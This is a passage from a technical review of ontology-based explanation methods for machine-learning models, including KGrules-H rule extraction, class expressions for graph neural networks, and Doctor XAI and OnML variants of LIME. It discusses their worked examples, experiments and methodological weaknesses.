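- degree = |cert(q) ∩ pos| / |cert(q) ∪ pos|

Liartis and colleagues compare four rules:

| Rule | Condition | Certain answers | Recall | Precision | Degree | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sore throat and lung finding | p3, p4, p5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |
| 2 | cough | p4, p5 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.67 | none |
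| 3 | sore throat | p1, p3, p4, p5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | p1 |
| 4 | dyspnoea | p2, p3 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.25 | p2 |

The degree falls both when a rule misses positive examples and when it covers other examples. It avoids the weakness of the coverage score that Dalal and colleagues used for neurons, because an expression that is true of no example gets a degree of 0 instead of 0.99.

Rule 1 depends on the TBox, because no doctor recorded a "lung finding" for anyone. A reasoner derives one for p3 from the axiom that dyspnoea is a lung finding. For p4 and p5, it uses the axioms that dry and loose coughs are coughs and that a cough is a lung finding. Without the TBox, the three patients share only a sore throat, and p1 has that too. An exact explanation would then need a separate rule for each of the three. If only the axiom about dyspnoea were missing, rule 1 would no longer cover p3, and its recall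 would fall to 0.67.

Rule 1 has perfect scores, but other explanations fit the data equally well. For example, "at least two findings" would also be a perfect rule, because p3, p4 and p5 have two recorded findings each, while p1 and p2 have one. A conjunctive query can't express this rule, because y and z can stand for the same finding, so the conditions hasFinding(x, y) and hasFinding(x, z) also hold for a patient with only one.

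### When a rule is correct

Liartis and colleagues define a rule as correct if it follows logically from the descriptions, the list of examples and the model's outputs. They then state a theorem that provides a simpler test:

A rule for class C is correct if and only if cert(q) ⊆ pos.

Rules 1 and 2 are correct by this test, and rules 3 and 4 are not. A correct rule may cover just one example, so recall matters as well. An incorrect rule can still be useful if its exceptions are listed with it. Rule 3, for instance, becomes correct if we leave out p1.

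To see why a correct rule passes the test, suppose a patient e is a certain answer. Then e meets the conditions in every situation compatible with the data, so the rule puts e in the class in all of them. The class name occurs only in the facts that record the model's outputs, not in the descriptions, so the model must have put e in the class.

The proof of the converse has a gap. A patient can meet the conditions in some situation compatible with the data without being a certain answer, because description logics do not treat a missing fact as false. For example, p1 may have a cough that no doctor recorded. Rule 2 would then fail, since nothing puts p1 in the class. Rule 2 therefore does not follow from the data, although it passes the test. The theorem holds if we treat everything that the descriptions don't imply as false. In practice, a rule is "correct" if no example in the set is known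 to meet its conditions while the model puts that example in another class. This does not guarantee that the rule holds for the patients themselves, whose descriptions may be incomplete, or for patients outside the set.

### Searching for rules

A program cannot try every query, because there may be infinitely many. The main algorithm, KGrules-H, starts from the full description of each positive example and generalises step by step:

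1. Apply the TBox to the ABox until no new facts appear. For instance, p4's dry cough also becomes a Cough, a LungFinding and a Finding.
2. Turn each positive example's description into a query by replacing the names of individuals with variables. This is the example's most specific query.
3. Compare the queries in pairs. For each variable in one query, count the conditions that its closest counterpart in the other query lacks, and add up the counts in both directions.
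4. Merge the two most similar queries into one that covers the examples of both, save the result and put it in place of the two.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until one query is left. From n examples, this produces n − 1 merged queries.
6. Find the certain answers of each merged query among all the examples, and calculate its recall, precision and degree.

For the cough model, the queries for p4 and p5 differ by 2, because one has a dry cough and the other a loose one. The query for p3 differs from each by 3. The program therefore merges p4 and p5 first, which gives "sore throat and cough". Merging this with p3 gives "sore throat and lung finding", which is rule 1. The program would never find rule 2, because it keeps every condition the merged examples share. That includes the sore throat, even though "cough" alone would be enough.

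The exact way to merge two queries is to form their *query least common subsumer*, the most specific query that is at least as general as both. The program pairs every variable of one query with every variable of the other and keeps the conditions they share. For p4 and p5, this produces a sore throat, a cough and two mixed pairs known only to be a Finding. The program then deletes the mixed pairs because the sore throat and the cough already satisfy their conditions.

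With this way of merging, the last query has the fewest exceptions of all queries that cover every positive example, because any other such query is at least as general and so has at least the same certain answers. If a perfect query exists, the last query is therefore perfect too.

The last query can become very large. If there are n descriptions with m variables each, it can have up to mⁿ variables before any deletions. For ten patients with three variables each, as p4 has, that is 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Deleting every redundant condition is also a very hard problem (coNP-complete), so the program uses an approximate method.

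Liartis and colleagues also offer two variants that need less computation, but neither guarantees the best query. KGrules-HT discards merged queries with more than t variables, which limits the running time to the order of n³ + n²t² + nt⁴. Greedy matching pairs each variable with at most one variable of the other query, so a merged query never has more variables than the smaller of the two.

Step 1 also limits the choice of ontology, because an axiom such as "every person has a parent who is a person" would make the program add new people forever. This can happen even in simple logics such as DL-Lite, the family Papi and colleagues use for their mappings.

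### Mushrooms and planted biases

Liartis and colleagues first compared KGrules-H with two rule learners for tables, RuleMatrix and Skope-rules. They used a public table of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 features, and turned each feature value into a concept, such as CapShapeBell. This experiment had no TBox. The model was a small neural network that classified every mushroom correctly. They selected correct rules from each KGrules-H run and measured the fidelity of all three methods on mushrooms that they had held back:

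| Examples used to find the rules | KGrules-H | RuleMatrix | Skope-rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.7% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| 200 | 93.4% | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| 600 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |

With few examples, the rules from KGrules-H were too specific and missed some mushrooms, but never covered a wrong one. With 4,000 examples, KGrules-H and RuleMatrix both matched the network perfectly, but KGrules-H used ten rules with about 14 conditions each, whereas RuleMatrix used seven rules with an average of 1.4. A reader would have to go through about 140 conditions instead of 10, so KGrules-H has no clear advantage for ordinary tables.

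The second experiment used CLEVR-Hans3, a collection of computer-generated pictures of geometric objects. Its creators planted a bias in two of its three classes:

| Class | Definition | Bias in the training and validation pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is always grey |
| 2 | a small metal cube and a small sphere | the small sphere is always metal |
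| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | none |

The test pictures do not have these biases. An image network that reached 99.4% accuracy on the validation pictures recognised 16% of the class 1 test pictures, 98% of class 2 and nearly all of class 3. Liartis and colleagues used the 2,250 test pictures as the explanation dataset and took their descriptions from the collection's own object lists.

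The network put 125 pictures in class 1. The correct rule with the highest recall required a large grey cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object. To find out which conditions mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Conditions | Pictures in the network's class 1 | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| large grey cube, large cylinder, large metal object | 83 | 0 |
| large cube, large cylinder, large metal object | 108 | 547 |
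| large grey cube, large cylinder | 93 | 0 |

The rule stays correct and covers more of the class without the metal object, but without "grey" it also covers hundreds of pictures that the network puts in other classes. The method therefore found the planted bias in class 1.

It did not clearly find the bias in class 2. The rule with the highest degree for that class required a metal cube and a small metal object, with a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.80. A single small metal cube meets both conditions, so the rule does not show that the network needs a metal sphere. The network may have learned little of this bias, though, because it recognised 98% of the class 2 test pictures that lacked it.

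The result for class 1 depends on how the researchers chose and described the pictures. In the validation pictures, every large cube in class 1 is grey, so removing "grey" from the rule would probably have changed little. The descriptions also had to include colour for "grey" to appear in the rule. A builder who suspects no particular bias therefore needs varied examples and a broad vocabulary, though a broad vocabulary has a drawback, discussed below.

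For class 3, the rule with the highest degree was the true definition, with a precision of 0.99 and two exceptions. Both exceptions were pictures containing a large grey cube, and the network had put them in class 1, which shows the same bias again. The best correct rule for class 3 involved five objects and covered only 42% of the pictures in the class, so a rule with a few exceptions can be more informative than one with none.

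### Photographs and handwritten digits

The third experiment is the only one with a substantial TBox. The model was a public image network trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Liartis and colleagues examined "desert sand" and "desert road", the two classes it confused most. Their explanation dataset was 273 photographs from Visual Genome, a collection of images annotated with objects and the relations between them. The TBox came from WordNet, an English dictionary database that arranges words from specific to general. The vocabulary had 1,155 concepts and 226 roles.

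The rule with the highest degree for "desert road" was that the photograph shows an animal (precision 0.72, recall 0.84). For "desert sand", it was that the photograph shows a road and an "instrumentality", a WordNet concept that covers vehicles and other equipment (precision 0.92, recall 0.56). So the network seemed to call photographs of roads "sand" and photographs of animals "road". Heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the network supported this in several photographs, though in one of them the network seemed to react mainly to dry grass.

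Liartis and colleagues suspect mislabelled training photographs. Someone may instead have put the class names in the wrong order. If the network's outputs were in the order road, sand, vegetation, but the names were listed as sand, vegetation, road, then roads would appear as "sand" and desert vegetation as "road". Animals often stand among vegetation, so this would fit both rules. This is only a guess, but a developer could test it in minutes by giving the network a few photographs of bare sand.

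The ontology made the finding easier to see, because "animal" covers giraffes and other species in one rule. But it also allows uninformative rules. The rule with the highest recall for "desert sand" was that the photograph shows a physical entity. Its precision of 0.49 equals the proportion of the 273 photographs that belong to that class, so the rule excludes none of them. Recall alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing which rules to show.

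In the last experiment, a program described 250 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection as sets of intersecting lines with a position, angle and length. Liartis and colleagues deliberately included oddly drawn digits, so the network classified only 73% of the 250 correctly, compared with 99.2% of the whole test set. The rules therefore describe the network's behaviour on an unusual mix of digits.

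The best correct rule for 0 involved six lines and was understandable only as a drawing. It also covered a 6 that the network had misclassified as a 0, apparently because the loop of the 6 reached the top of the image. The best correct rule for 1 covered only two of the 30 images in that class. A 1 is often a single vertical line, which other digits also contain. A rule would have to say that a 1 has no other lines, but a conjunctive query cannot express this because it has no "not".

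Nobody has to take these results on trust. ails-lab's *KGRules-H*, the published code, has options for the mushroom, CLEVR-Hans3 and MNIST data.

### Summaries of predictions

The model never receives the annotations, so its predictions may depend on something else. Liartis and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that an earlier critic would call their results a "summary of predictions" instead of explanations. The Semantic Web Journal's open reviews of their paper contain the same objection. One reviewer suggested that the cough model might respond to the length of a recording or the strength of the cough, in which case rules about symptoms would mislead users.

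The researchers replied that the rules are still useful indicators, and that users control which information the rules take into account by choosing the vocabulary. The second point does not answer the objection, because the vocabulary determines which rules the search can find but has no effect on the model. Suppose the model's output depends only on whether a recording is short, and the recordings of p3, p4 and p5 are the short ones. A doctor with a vocabulary of symptoms gets rule 1, while a developer with a vocabulary of sound properties gets "short recording". Both rules have perfect scores, but only the developer's rule contains the property the model uses.

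More examples can help separate the two rules, provided they include long recordings from patients with a sore throat and a cough, and short ones from patients without these symptoms. The unbiased test pictures separated the rules for the grey cubes in the same way. Even then, a third property may occur together with the symptoms. After the revision, a reviewer for the Semantic Web Journal still considered the possible mismatch a problem, but judged the framework useful and was inclined to accept the paper.

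Reviewers also objected that the exceptions are often the cases that most need explaining and may hide a bias. The researchers added a discussion of this and left a systematic treatment for later. When there are only two exceptions, as in class 3, a person can look at each picture. The "animal" rule has about 46, which is too many for most users to compare by eye. One remedy would be to rerun the search with the exceptions as the positive set.

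### Perfect rules by chance

Liartis and colleagues warn that a rule can also fit the examples by chance. Richer descriptions allow more queries, which makes it more likely that one of them separates the examples perfectly but doesn't hold for new ones.

Suppose we describe the five patients with 100 irrelevant concepts, each of which applies to each patient with a probability of one half. Each concept has a 1/2⁵ = 1/32 chance of applying to exactly {p3, p4, p5}, so the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. If rules may combine two concepts, there are 4,950 pairs, and each is a perfect rule with a probability of (1/4)³ × (3/4)² ≈ 0.0088. We should therefore expect about 44 perfect but meaningless rules from pairs alone.

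The desert photographs are a less extreme case, but their rules could also match by chance. The best correct rule for "desert road" required a field, a natural object, a giraffe, a body part and a woody plant, and it covered 16 photographs. If someone had proposed this rule in advance, the chance of all 16 falling into the right class by luck would be less than one in 50,000. But the search chose it from a vocabulary of more than 1,000 concepts, which allows trillions of combinations of five.

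Liartis and colleagues consider a proper statistical measure difficult because the space of queries is so complex. They used held-back examples for the mushrooms and heatmaps for the photographs. A builder can also shuffle the model's outputs among the examples, rerun the whole search and record the best degree, repeating this perhaps 100 times. If shuffled outputs often produce rules as good as the real ones, the real rules are no evidence about the model. This test takes computing time but doesn't require a theory of the query space.

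### Class expressions for graph neural networks

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as people linked to their publications, by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring nodes. If the graph is a knowledge graph, it already resembles an ABox, with nodes as individuals, node types as concepts and links as roles, so it needs little or no extra annotation. The class expression learners described earlier can search for an expression that fits the nodes the network puts in a class.

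*Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) applies this idea to graphs with several types of nodes and links. Most other methods give a subgraph, a small piece of the graph, as the explanation. Köhler and Heindorf argue that this is too limited when a class has several sufficient explanations.

Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf (2024), in *EDGE*, compared class expressions with subgraphs on three public graphs. The networks had to predict whether a person belongs to the largest group in a research institute (AIFB), whether a molecule causes mutations (MUTAG) and which of two types a rock unit is (BGS). CELOE and EvoLearner, two learners from the Ontolearn library, produced the class expressions. PGExplainer and SubgraphX produced the subgraphs. The table shows fidelity, averaged over five runs:

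| Data | Always the more common class | CELOE | EvoLearner | PGExplainer | SubgraphX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFB | about 57% | 73.9% | 66.7% | 90.0% | 83.9% |
| MUTAG | about 66% | 68.2% | 69.4% | 75.6% | 74.4% |
| BGS | about 65% | 49.0% | 53.8% | 70.3% | 69.7% |

The paper does not include the column for the more common class, but we can calculate it from the paper's figures. If A is the fidelity, P the precision and R the recall, the share of nodes that the network puts in the positive class is (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P). On BGS this is about 35%, so always answering "no" would match the network on about 65% of the rock units. Both class expression learners matched it on fewer than that, and on MUTAG they did only slightly better than always answering "yes".

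Sapkota and colleagues emphasise that the class expressions had high recall, for example 0.947 for EvoLearner on BGS. But the precision there was only 0.435, so the expressions covered most of the rock units, including many that the network put in the other class. The comparison with SubgraphX is somewhat unfair to class expressions, because a class expression has to fit the whole class, while SubgraphX creates a new explanation for every node. Finding class expressions on BGS took about six minutes, compared with one hour for SubgraphX and twelve hours for PGExplainer.

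On MUTAG, EvoLearner learned from the network's outputs, but its expressions agreed slightly more often with the true labels (71.8%) than with the network (69.4%). The expressions may therefore describe the molecules better than they describe the network, which would be an example of the "summary of predictions" problem.

Later work tries to tie the logic more closely to the network. In the 2026 conference paper *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues criticise rule-based methods for measuring fidelity on intermediate concepts that users cannot interpret. They build rules from conditions that reflect how the network passes information between nodes, and measure fidelity on the final explanations shown to users. Class expressions largely avoid this criticism because they use the graph's own vocabulary, but they do not reflect the network's computation. In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean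 Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) study networks that average over neighbouring nodes and aim for sound explanations, a stricter standard than agreement on a set of test cases.

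## Explaining one prediction by varying related inputs together

A tree or rule that describes a whole model can be wrong about a particular patient or applicant. A local surrogate only has to match the model's outputs on inputs similar to that case. To train it, a program makes altered copies of the case, or of similar cases, and records the model's output for each. An ontology can determine which parts of a case the program alters together.

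### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in 2016. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) gives a short account of its use on text, and Lai, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *Ontology-based Interpretable Machine Learning for Textual Data*, state the formulas. For a text x and a model f, the steps are:

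1. Make many copies of x and delete random words from each. Describe each copy z by a list z′ with a 1 for every word that remains and a 0 for every word that is gone.
2. Submit the copies to the model and record its scores f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original: φ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). The number σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model g(z′) = w · z′ that minimises Σ φ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + T(g), where T(g) is a penalty for using many words.
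5. Show the user the words with the largest weights in w.

One explanation can take thousands of calls to the model, and it can change from run to run because the copies are random. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists this instability among LIME's main problems. Many variants are designed to reduce it, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys those that choose the copies more carefully or fit a tree instead of a linear model.

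Deleting inputs independently causes a further difficulty when several of them mean nearly the same thing. Suppose a model outputs 1 for every patient with at least one disorder of the body's salt and acid balance, and 0 for everyone else. A patient has three codes for such disorders: 276.1, 276.2 and 276.4. If LIME deletes each code with a probability of one half, all three are gone in only one copy out of eight. With equal weights for all copies and no penalty, the best linear model is

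g = 0.5 + 0.25 · (276.1) + 0.25 · (276.2) + 0.25 · (276.4).

Each code looks only mildly important. The linear model also predicts 0.5 for a patient with none of the codes, where the true output is 0. If the program deletes the three codes together, the output switches from 1 to 0 and the group correctly gets a weight of 1.

Changing inputs independently can also produce patients who could not exist, such as one with diabetic nerve damage but no diabetes. The model's output for such a patient may mean little, as with Trepan's invented applicants.

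### Finding similar patients

*Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) uses an ontology to deal with both difficulties. It explains Doctor AI, a neural network that takes a patient's hospital visits in order and predicts the diagnoses at the next one. The input is a list of visits, each a list of ICD-9 codes. Doctor XAI first finds real patients with similar histories, which requires a distance between codes, between visits and between whole histories.

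For codes, it uses Wu-Palmer similarity. Let L be the lowest common ancestor of the codes c₁ and c₂, R the root of the hierarchy, and d the number of steps between two points:

WuP(c₁, c₂) = 2 · d(L, R) / (d(c₁, L) + d(c₂, L) + 2 · d(L, R)).

Two sibling codes are each one step from their parent. If the parent is two steps from the root, their similarity is (2 · 2) / (1 + 1 + 2 · 2) = 4/6, or about 0.67. Two codes whose only common ancestor is the root have a similarity of 0, and a code has a similarity of 1 with itself.

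The result depends on how many levels the hierarchy has. In ICD-9, the parent of 276.1 and 276.2 is three steps from the root, which raises their similarity to 6/8, or 0.75. If the publishers inserted another level above the parent, the calculated similarity of the two disorders would rise even if medical knowledge about them had not changed.

The distance between two visits is the smallest total for a series of edits that turns one list of codes into the other. Inserting or deleting a code adds 1 to the total, and replacing c₁ with c₂ adds 1 − WuP(c₁, c₂). In the toy tree, replacing a code with its sibling therefore adds 0.33. This kind of distance comes from comparing strings of letters, where order matters, but the order of codes within a visit has no meaning. The lists [276.1, 530.1] and [530.1, 276.1] contain the same diagnoses but are 2 apart, because these codes have only the root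 in common. Anyone reusing the method should at least sort the codes first.

Doctor XAI compares whole histories using dynamic time warping, which matches the visits of two patients in order, lets one visit match several consecutive visits of the other patient, and adds up the distances. Suppose one patient has the visits [276.1], [530.1] and another has [276.2], [276.2], [530.1]. In the toy tree, the best match pairs the first patient's first visit with both of the other's 276.2 visits, for a total distance of 0.33 + 0.33 + 0 ≈ 0.67. Patients who had similar illnesses at a different pace therefore count as similar.

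The program selects the k nearest patients, whom Panigutti and colleagues call real neighbours. It alters these neighbours instead of the patient in question because altered copies of a single patient might all get the same output, leaving the decision tree no differences to learn from.

### Masking all codes under one parent

From the real neighbours, Doctor XAI gets to an explanation in these steps:

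1. Pick a random code in a neighbour's history and delete every code in that history with the same parent. Repeat this to get many synthetic patients.
2. Submit the synthetic patients to the model and record its outputs.
3. Turn each history into a row of numbers, with one column per code.
4. Train a decision tree on these rows to predict the model's outputs.
5. Follow the original patient's path through the tree. The conditions on the path form the rule that explains the prediction.

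Panigutti and colleagues illustrate step 1 with this patient:

| Visit | Codes | After masking everything under 276 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276.1, 276.2 | none |
| 2 | 276.4, 530.1 | 530.1 |
| 3 | 507, 530 | 507, 530 |
| 4 | 276.2, 530.19 | 530.19 |

The program happened to pick 276.4, so all salt and acid disorders disappear from the history. The patient has seven different codes, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible maskings, most of which remove one variant of a condition and leave another. Grouping the codes under their parents, 276, 507 and 530, leaves only 2³ = 8 maskings, and each removes whole conditions.

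The ICD-9 hierarchy records only which diagnoses are kinds of others, so masking by parent does not always produce a plausible patient. Diabetes is coded 250, but diabetic nerve damage is coded 357.2, under nerve disorders. Masking 250 leaves 357.2 in place, which creates the impossible patient described above. An ontology with a role such as dueTo would let the program mask both codes.

Doctor XAI finds a code's parent by removing everything after the dot. This shortcut does not work at every level of every code system. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) points out that grouping ICD-10 codes by their first two characters gives groups that differ slightly from the official blocks. Looking up the parent in the published hierarchy is safer when masking at a more general level.

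### From visits to a rule

Step 3 is necessary because a decision tree needs one value per column. If a history has n visits, the value of code c is the sum of 1/2ⁿ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ over all visits i that contain c. The last visit contributes 0.5, the one before it 0.25, and so on. In the example, 507 gets 0.25 and 530.1 gets 0.125, while 276.2 gets 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625 because it occurs in the first and last visits. Recent diagnoses dominate, so a code that occurs only in the last of four visits has a higher value (0.5) than one that occurs in all three earlier visits (0.4375).

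Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, print a rule for a patient whom the model expects to have a heart attack:

| Code | Meaning | Patient's value | Condition in the tree | Published wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V45.82 | earlier balloon treatment of a heart artery | 0.75 | above 0.3125 | diagnosed at least once in the last two visits |
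| 414.01 | narrowed heart arteries | 0.75 | above 0.375 | diagnosed at least once in the last two visits |
| 357.2 | diabetic nerve damage | 0 | at most 0.34375 | not diagnosed in the last visit |

To make the sentences readable, the program rounds each threshold to a multiple of 0.25, always in the direction that makes the condition easier to meet. The sentences are therefore looser than the tree's conditions. For example, someone with V45.82 only in the second-to-last visit has a value of 0.25, which fits the sentence but not the condition, so the tree might predict something else.

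The rule is also more specific than the evidence supports. When the program creates a synthetic patient, it keeps or removes all codes under 414 together, so only differences between the real neighbours can lead the tree to use 414.01 rather than a related code. Using parent codes such as 414 as the tree's columns would give a rule about the same groups of codes that the program varied when testing the model.

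The last condition could mislead a doctor. Diabetes makes heart attacks more likely, yet the rule lists the absence of a diabetic complication among the reasons for predicting a heart attack. The condition only places the patient on one side of a split in the tree, and doesn't show that lacking the complication raises the risk.

### How closely the trees imitate the model

Panigutti and colleagues tested Doctor XAI on 1,000 patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston intensive-care database. They explained the ten diagnosis groups the model ranked most likely for each patient. Because each output is a set of groups, they measured fidelity as an F1 score between the tree's groups and the model's, rather than as the share of identical outputs.

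Masking was compared with a method that needs no ontology. This method draws a value for each code separately from a normal distribution with the neighbours' average and standard deviation, then converts the values back into visits. The resulting synthetic patients are often implausible. Suppose one of ten neighbours has a certain code, in the last visit only, and so has a value of 0.5 for it while the others have 0. The average is then 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.15. In a history of three visits, the code appears whenever the drawn value exceeds 0.125, so about 31% of the synthetic patients have the diagnosis, compared with 10% of the neighbours. The same happens independently for other rare diagnoses.

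The table shows the average fidelity of trees trained on synthetic patients, with that of trees trained only on the real neighbours in brackets:

| Neighbours chosen by | Synthetic patients made by | k = 10 | k = 30 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontology | Masking | 0.89 (0.81) | 0.85 (0.77) | 0.79 (0.12) |
| Ontology | Independent draws | 0.73 (0.70) | 0.62 (0.67) | 0.76 (0.10) |
| Shared codes | Independent draws | 0.77 (0.71) | 0.47 (0.69) | 0.78 (0.68) |

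At k = 10, fidelity was 0.89 with the ontology and 0.77 without it. The advantage was much larger at k = 30 (0.85 and 0.47) and almost disappeared at k = 50 (0.79 and 0.78). Choosing neighbours by ontology did not help by itself, since the middle row is slightly below the bottom one at k = 10 and k = 50. Any benefit seems to come from masking.

But the comparison is biased towards masking. Panigutti and colleagues tested each variant's trees on synthetic patients that the variant had generated and held back from training, and they do not describe a common test set. The bracketed figures, for the real-data trees, give an idea of how much this matters. With ontology-based neighbours, these trees learn from the same ten patients whichever way the program makes its synthetic ones, yet they scored 0.81 on masked patients and 0.70 on independently drawn ones. The masked patients are therefore easier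 to predict by about 0.11. The synthetic-data trees scored 0.89 and 0.73, a gap of 0.16, so the easier test could account for about two thirds of that gap.

A fairer test would score every tree on the same real patients, whose data none of the programs had used. Until someone does this, the figures are good evidence that a tree can imitate the model on masked histories, but only weak evidence that masking explains the model's prediction for the original patient more faithfully.

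Panigutti and colleagues also measured how well each tree reproduces the model's output for that patient, and nearly all averages were between 0.98 and 1.00. The measure is lenient because it appears to be 1 minus the share of the 272 diagnosis groups on which tree and model differ. If the model predicts ten groups and the tree predicts ten others, they differ on only 20 of 272, and the tree would still score 0.93. The trees trained on 50 ontology-based real neighbours also averaged 0.93, although their fidelity was only 0.10 to 0.12. The sudden drop in their fidelity remains unexplained.

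The model in this experiment was weak. On average, its ten most likely groups contained 35.0% of the diagnosis groups at the patient's next visit (recall@10 = 0.350), while listing the ten most frequent groups from earlier visits found 38.3%. The network beat this baseline only with longer lists, for example with a recall of 0.631 against 0.491 for 30 groups. Panigutti and colleagues respond that an explanation has to match the model whether or not the model is good. This is true of fidelity, but they explained the model's top ten predictions, for which a simple count was more accurate on average. A well-trained network may also be harder or easier to imitate.

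Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 patients with heart conditions from MIMIC-IV, where the retrained network reached a recall@10 of 0.48. They give no most-frequent baseline this time. Fidelity was 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86 with the ontology for k = 10, 20 and 30, compared with 0.80, 0.79 and 0.77 without it. The 0.47 from the earlier test did not recur, so it should not be taken as the typical size of the advantage. Each tree was again tested on synthetic patients, and there is still no sign that the trees shared a test set.

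### What clinicians did with the explanations

The same researchers built an interface that displays a patient's diagnoses as dots on a timeline, colours the ones in the rule and adds the rule in words. They tested it online with 45 healthcare workers and analysed the answers of 41, of whom 26 were nurses and 11 doctors. Each participant did the following for two similar patients:

1. Read the patient's history and estimate the chance of a heart attack in the near future, from 0 to 100%.
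2. See the system's suggestion, for one patient with an explanation and for the other without. The order varied between participants.
3. Give a final estimate.

The main measure was the weight of advice, |F − I| / |A − I|, where I is the participant's initial estimate, F is the final estimate and A is the system's suggestion, which was always 100%. The median weight was 0.33 with an explanation and 0.12 without one (p = 0.003). A participant who started at 40% would typically have moved to about 60% with an explanation and 47% without one.

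Participants followed the advice more, but their answers showed no significant difference in trust, in how much their confidence changed or in their intention to use the system. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues suggest that participants may not have noticed the explanation's influence, and they see a risk that people will rely too much on the system.

The study does not show whether that influence is good, because it included only patients for whom the model had correctly predicted a heart attack, so moving towards 100% was always right. Explanations do harm if they make people follow wrong suggestions just as readily, and testing for this would require including wrong predictions. The study also compared an explanation with no explanation, so it provides no evidence about whether the ontology made the explanations better.

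Almost all participants preferred the version with an explanation, though many found it overloaded and the ICD codes confusing. One wrote that it "just highlights the higher risk codes in the patients' record". Others said it lacked the time between visits, test results or any information about how reliable the system was. The researchers redesigned the interface to show a sentence first, then the relevant diagnoses, and the full history with codes only on request. Ten members of their own team judged the new version easier to use, but the researchers did not test it with clinicians.

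### Keeping related words together in a text

Lai and colleagues apply a similar idea to text. Their method, OnML, changes step 1 of LIME so that it keeps or removes some words together. They wrote an ontology of drug abuse with concepts such as Drug, AbuseBehavior, SideEffect and Symptom, and listed 506 terms under them, including slang. OnML pairs two words if the ontology directly connects their concepts and the words are close together in the same sentence, with a maximum distance of 3 for tweets.

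One of the paper's example sentences is "She knows that smoke causes addiction and headache." The ontology lists "smoke" as an abuse behaviour, "addiction" as a side effect and "headache" as a symptom. It links abuse behaviours directly to both side effects and symptoms, so OnML finds the pairs (smoke, addiction) and (smoke, headache). OnML does not pair "addiction" with "headache", because their concepts have no direct link.

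LIME would keep or remove each of the eight words independently, giving 2⁸ = 256 possible copies. OnML uses a single random draw to keep or remove both words of a pair together. The published formula covers only one pair and does not specify what happens when two pairs share a word. If the program joins the three words of two overlapping pairs into one unit, six units remain, giving 64 possible copies. Every copy that contains "causes addiction" then also contains "smoke", and the linear model gives the three words a single weight.

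The distance limit is meant to prevent false combinations. The sentence before this one in the example is "She uses orange juice and does not like weed." "Uses" and "weed" are too far apart to form a pair, so OnML does not report that she uses weed. But the limit does not detect negation, so "use" and "weed" would form a pair in "She does not use weed" because they are next to each other.

OnML then joins the pairs with phrases from OLLIE, a program that extracts the subject, verb and object from a sentence. For long texts, OnML also adds phrases that begin with words such as "not" or "without". For one tweet, LIME returns the separate words "weed" and "smoking", while OnML returns "i smoking weed".

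To test whether the chosen words matter to the model, Lai and colleagues deleted them from 300 tweets about drug abuse and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell. They deleted the same number of words for LIME as for OnML:

| Method | Fall in accuracy | Score change |
|---|---|---|
| OnML | 25.52% | 33.48% |
| LIME | 15.04% | 26.98% |
| OLLIE | 15.47% | 23.52% |

The accuracy column is more useful because their formula makes the score change depend on the weights of the fitted linear model as well as on the classifier's output.

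The improvement may have come from the choice of words rather than from keeping them together. Lai and colleagues collected the ontology's terms from the tweets by clustering and then had people remove unsuitable ones. Deleting drug terms from a tweet will naturally affect a drug-abuse classifier. Lai and colleagues could have separated the two effects by running ordinary LIME on the same terms.

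Their classifier is also linear (a support vector machine), so it essentially adds up a contribution from each term. If its terms are single words, "smoking" and "weed" have hardly any joint effect for OnML to detect. OnML's phrase may be easier to read, but LIME's separate words are closer to how this classifier works.

They also tested OnML on 300 mortgage complaints, with a neural network that chose the right category out of 16 in 53% of cases. Deleting OnML's explanations from the text again changed the scores most. Paid online workers then saw texts with their predicted labels and chose the best explanation for each, without knowing which method had produced it. They preferred OnML's explanations for both tweets and complaints. This tests how convincing a phrase is, and workers might prefer a fluent phrase even if the model ignores half of its words.

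### Newer methods for clinical records and text

For clinical data, some recent work builds the groups into the model instead of the explainer. *xMICD* (2026) measures how strongly a patient's diagnoses relate to each of a set of clinical groups and uses these values as the model's features. An ordinary explanation method then gives its results in terms of the groups, without special masking. *xMICD* reports that such models predict about as well as those that use uninterpretable embeddings. The method does not help explain an existing model, and its results can obscure differences between codes in the same group.

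*X-FEMR* (2026) also applies the surrogate approach, to a large model pretrained on health records. On predicting long hospital stays, the surrogate scored 0.443 and the original 0.417 on AUPRC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The developers take these scores as a sign that the surrogate approximates the original well, but they are weak evidence because a surrogate with a better score must rank some patients differently from the original. For those patients, its explanation may be wrong. Comparing the two models' outputs directly would be more informative.

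Knowledge graphs have entered LIME itself in Patterson and Tatonetti's *KG-LIME* (2024), which explains individual predictions of side effects from multiple sclerosis drugs.

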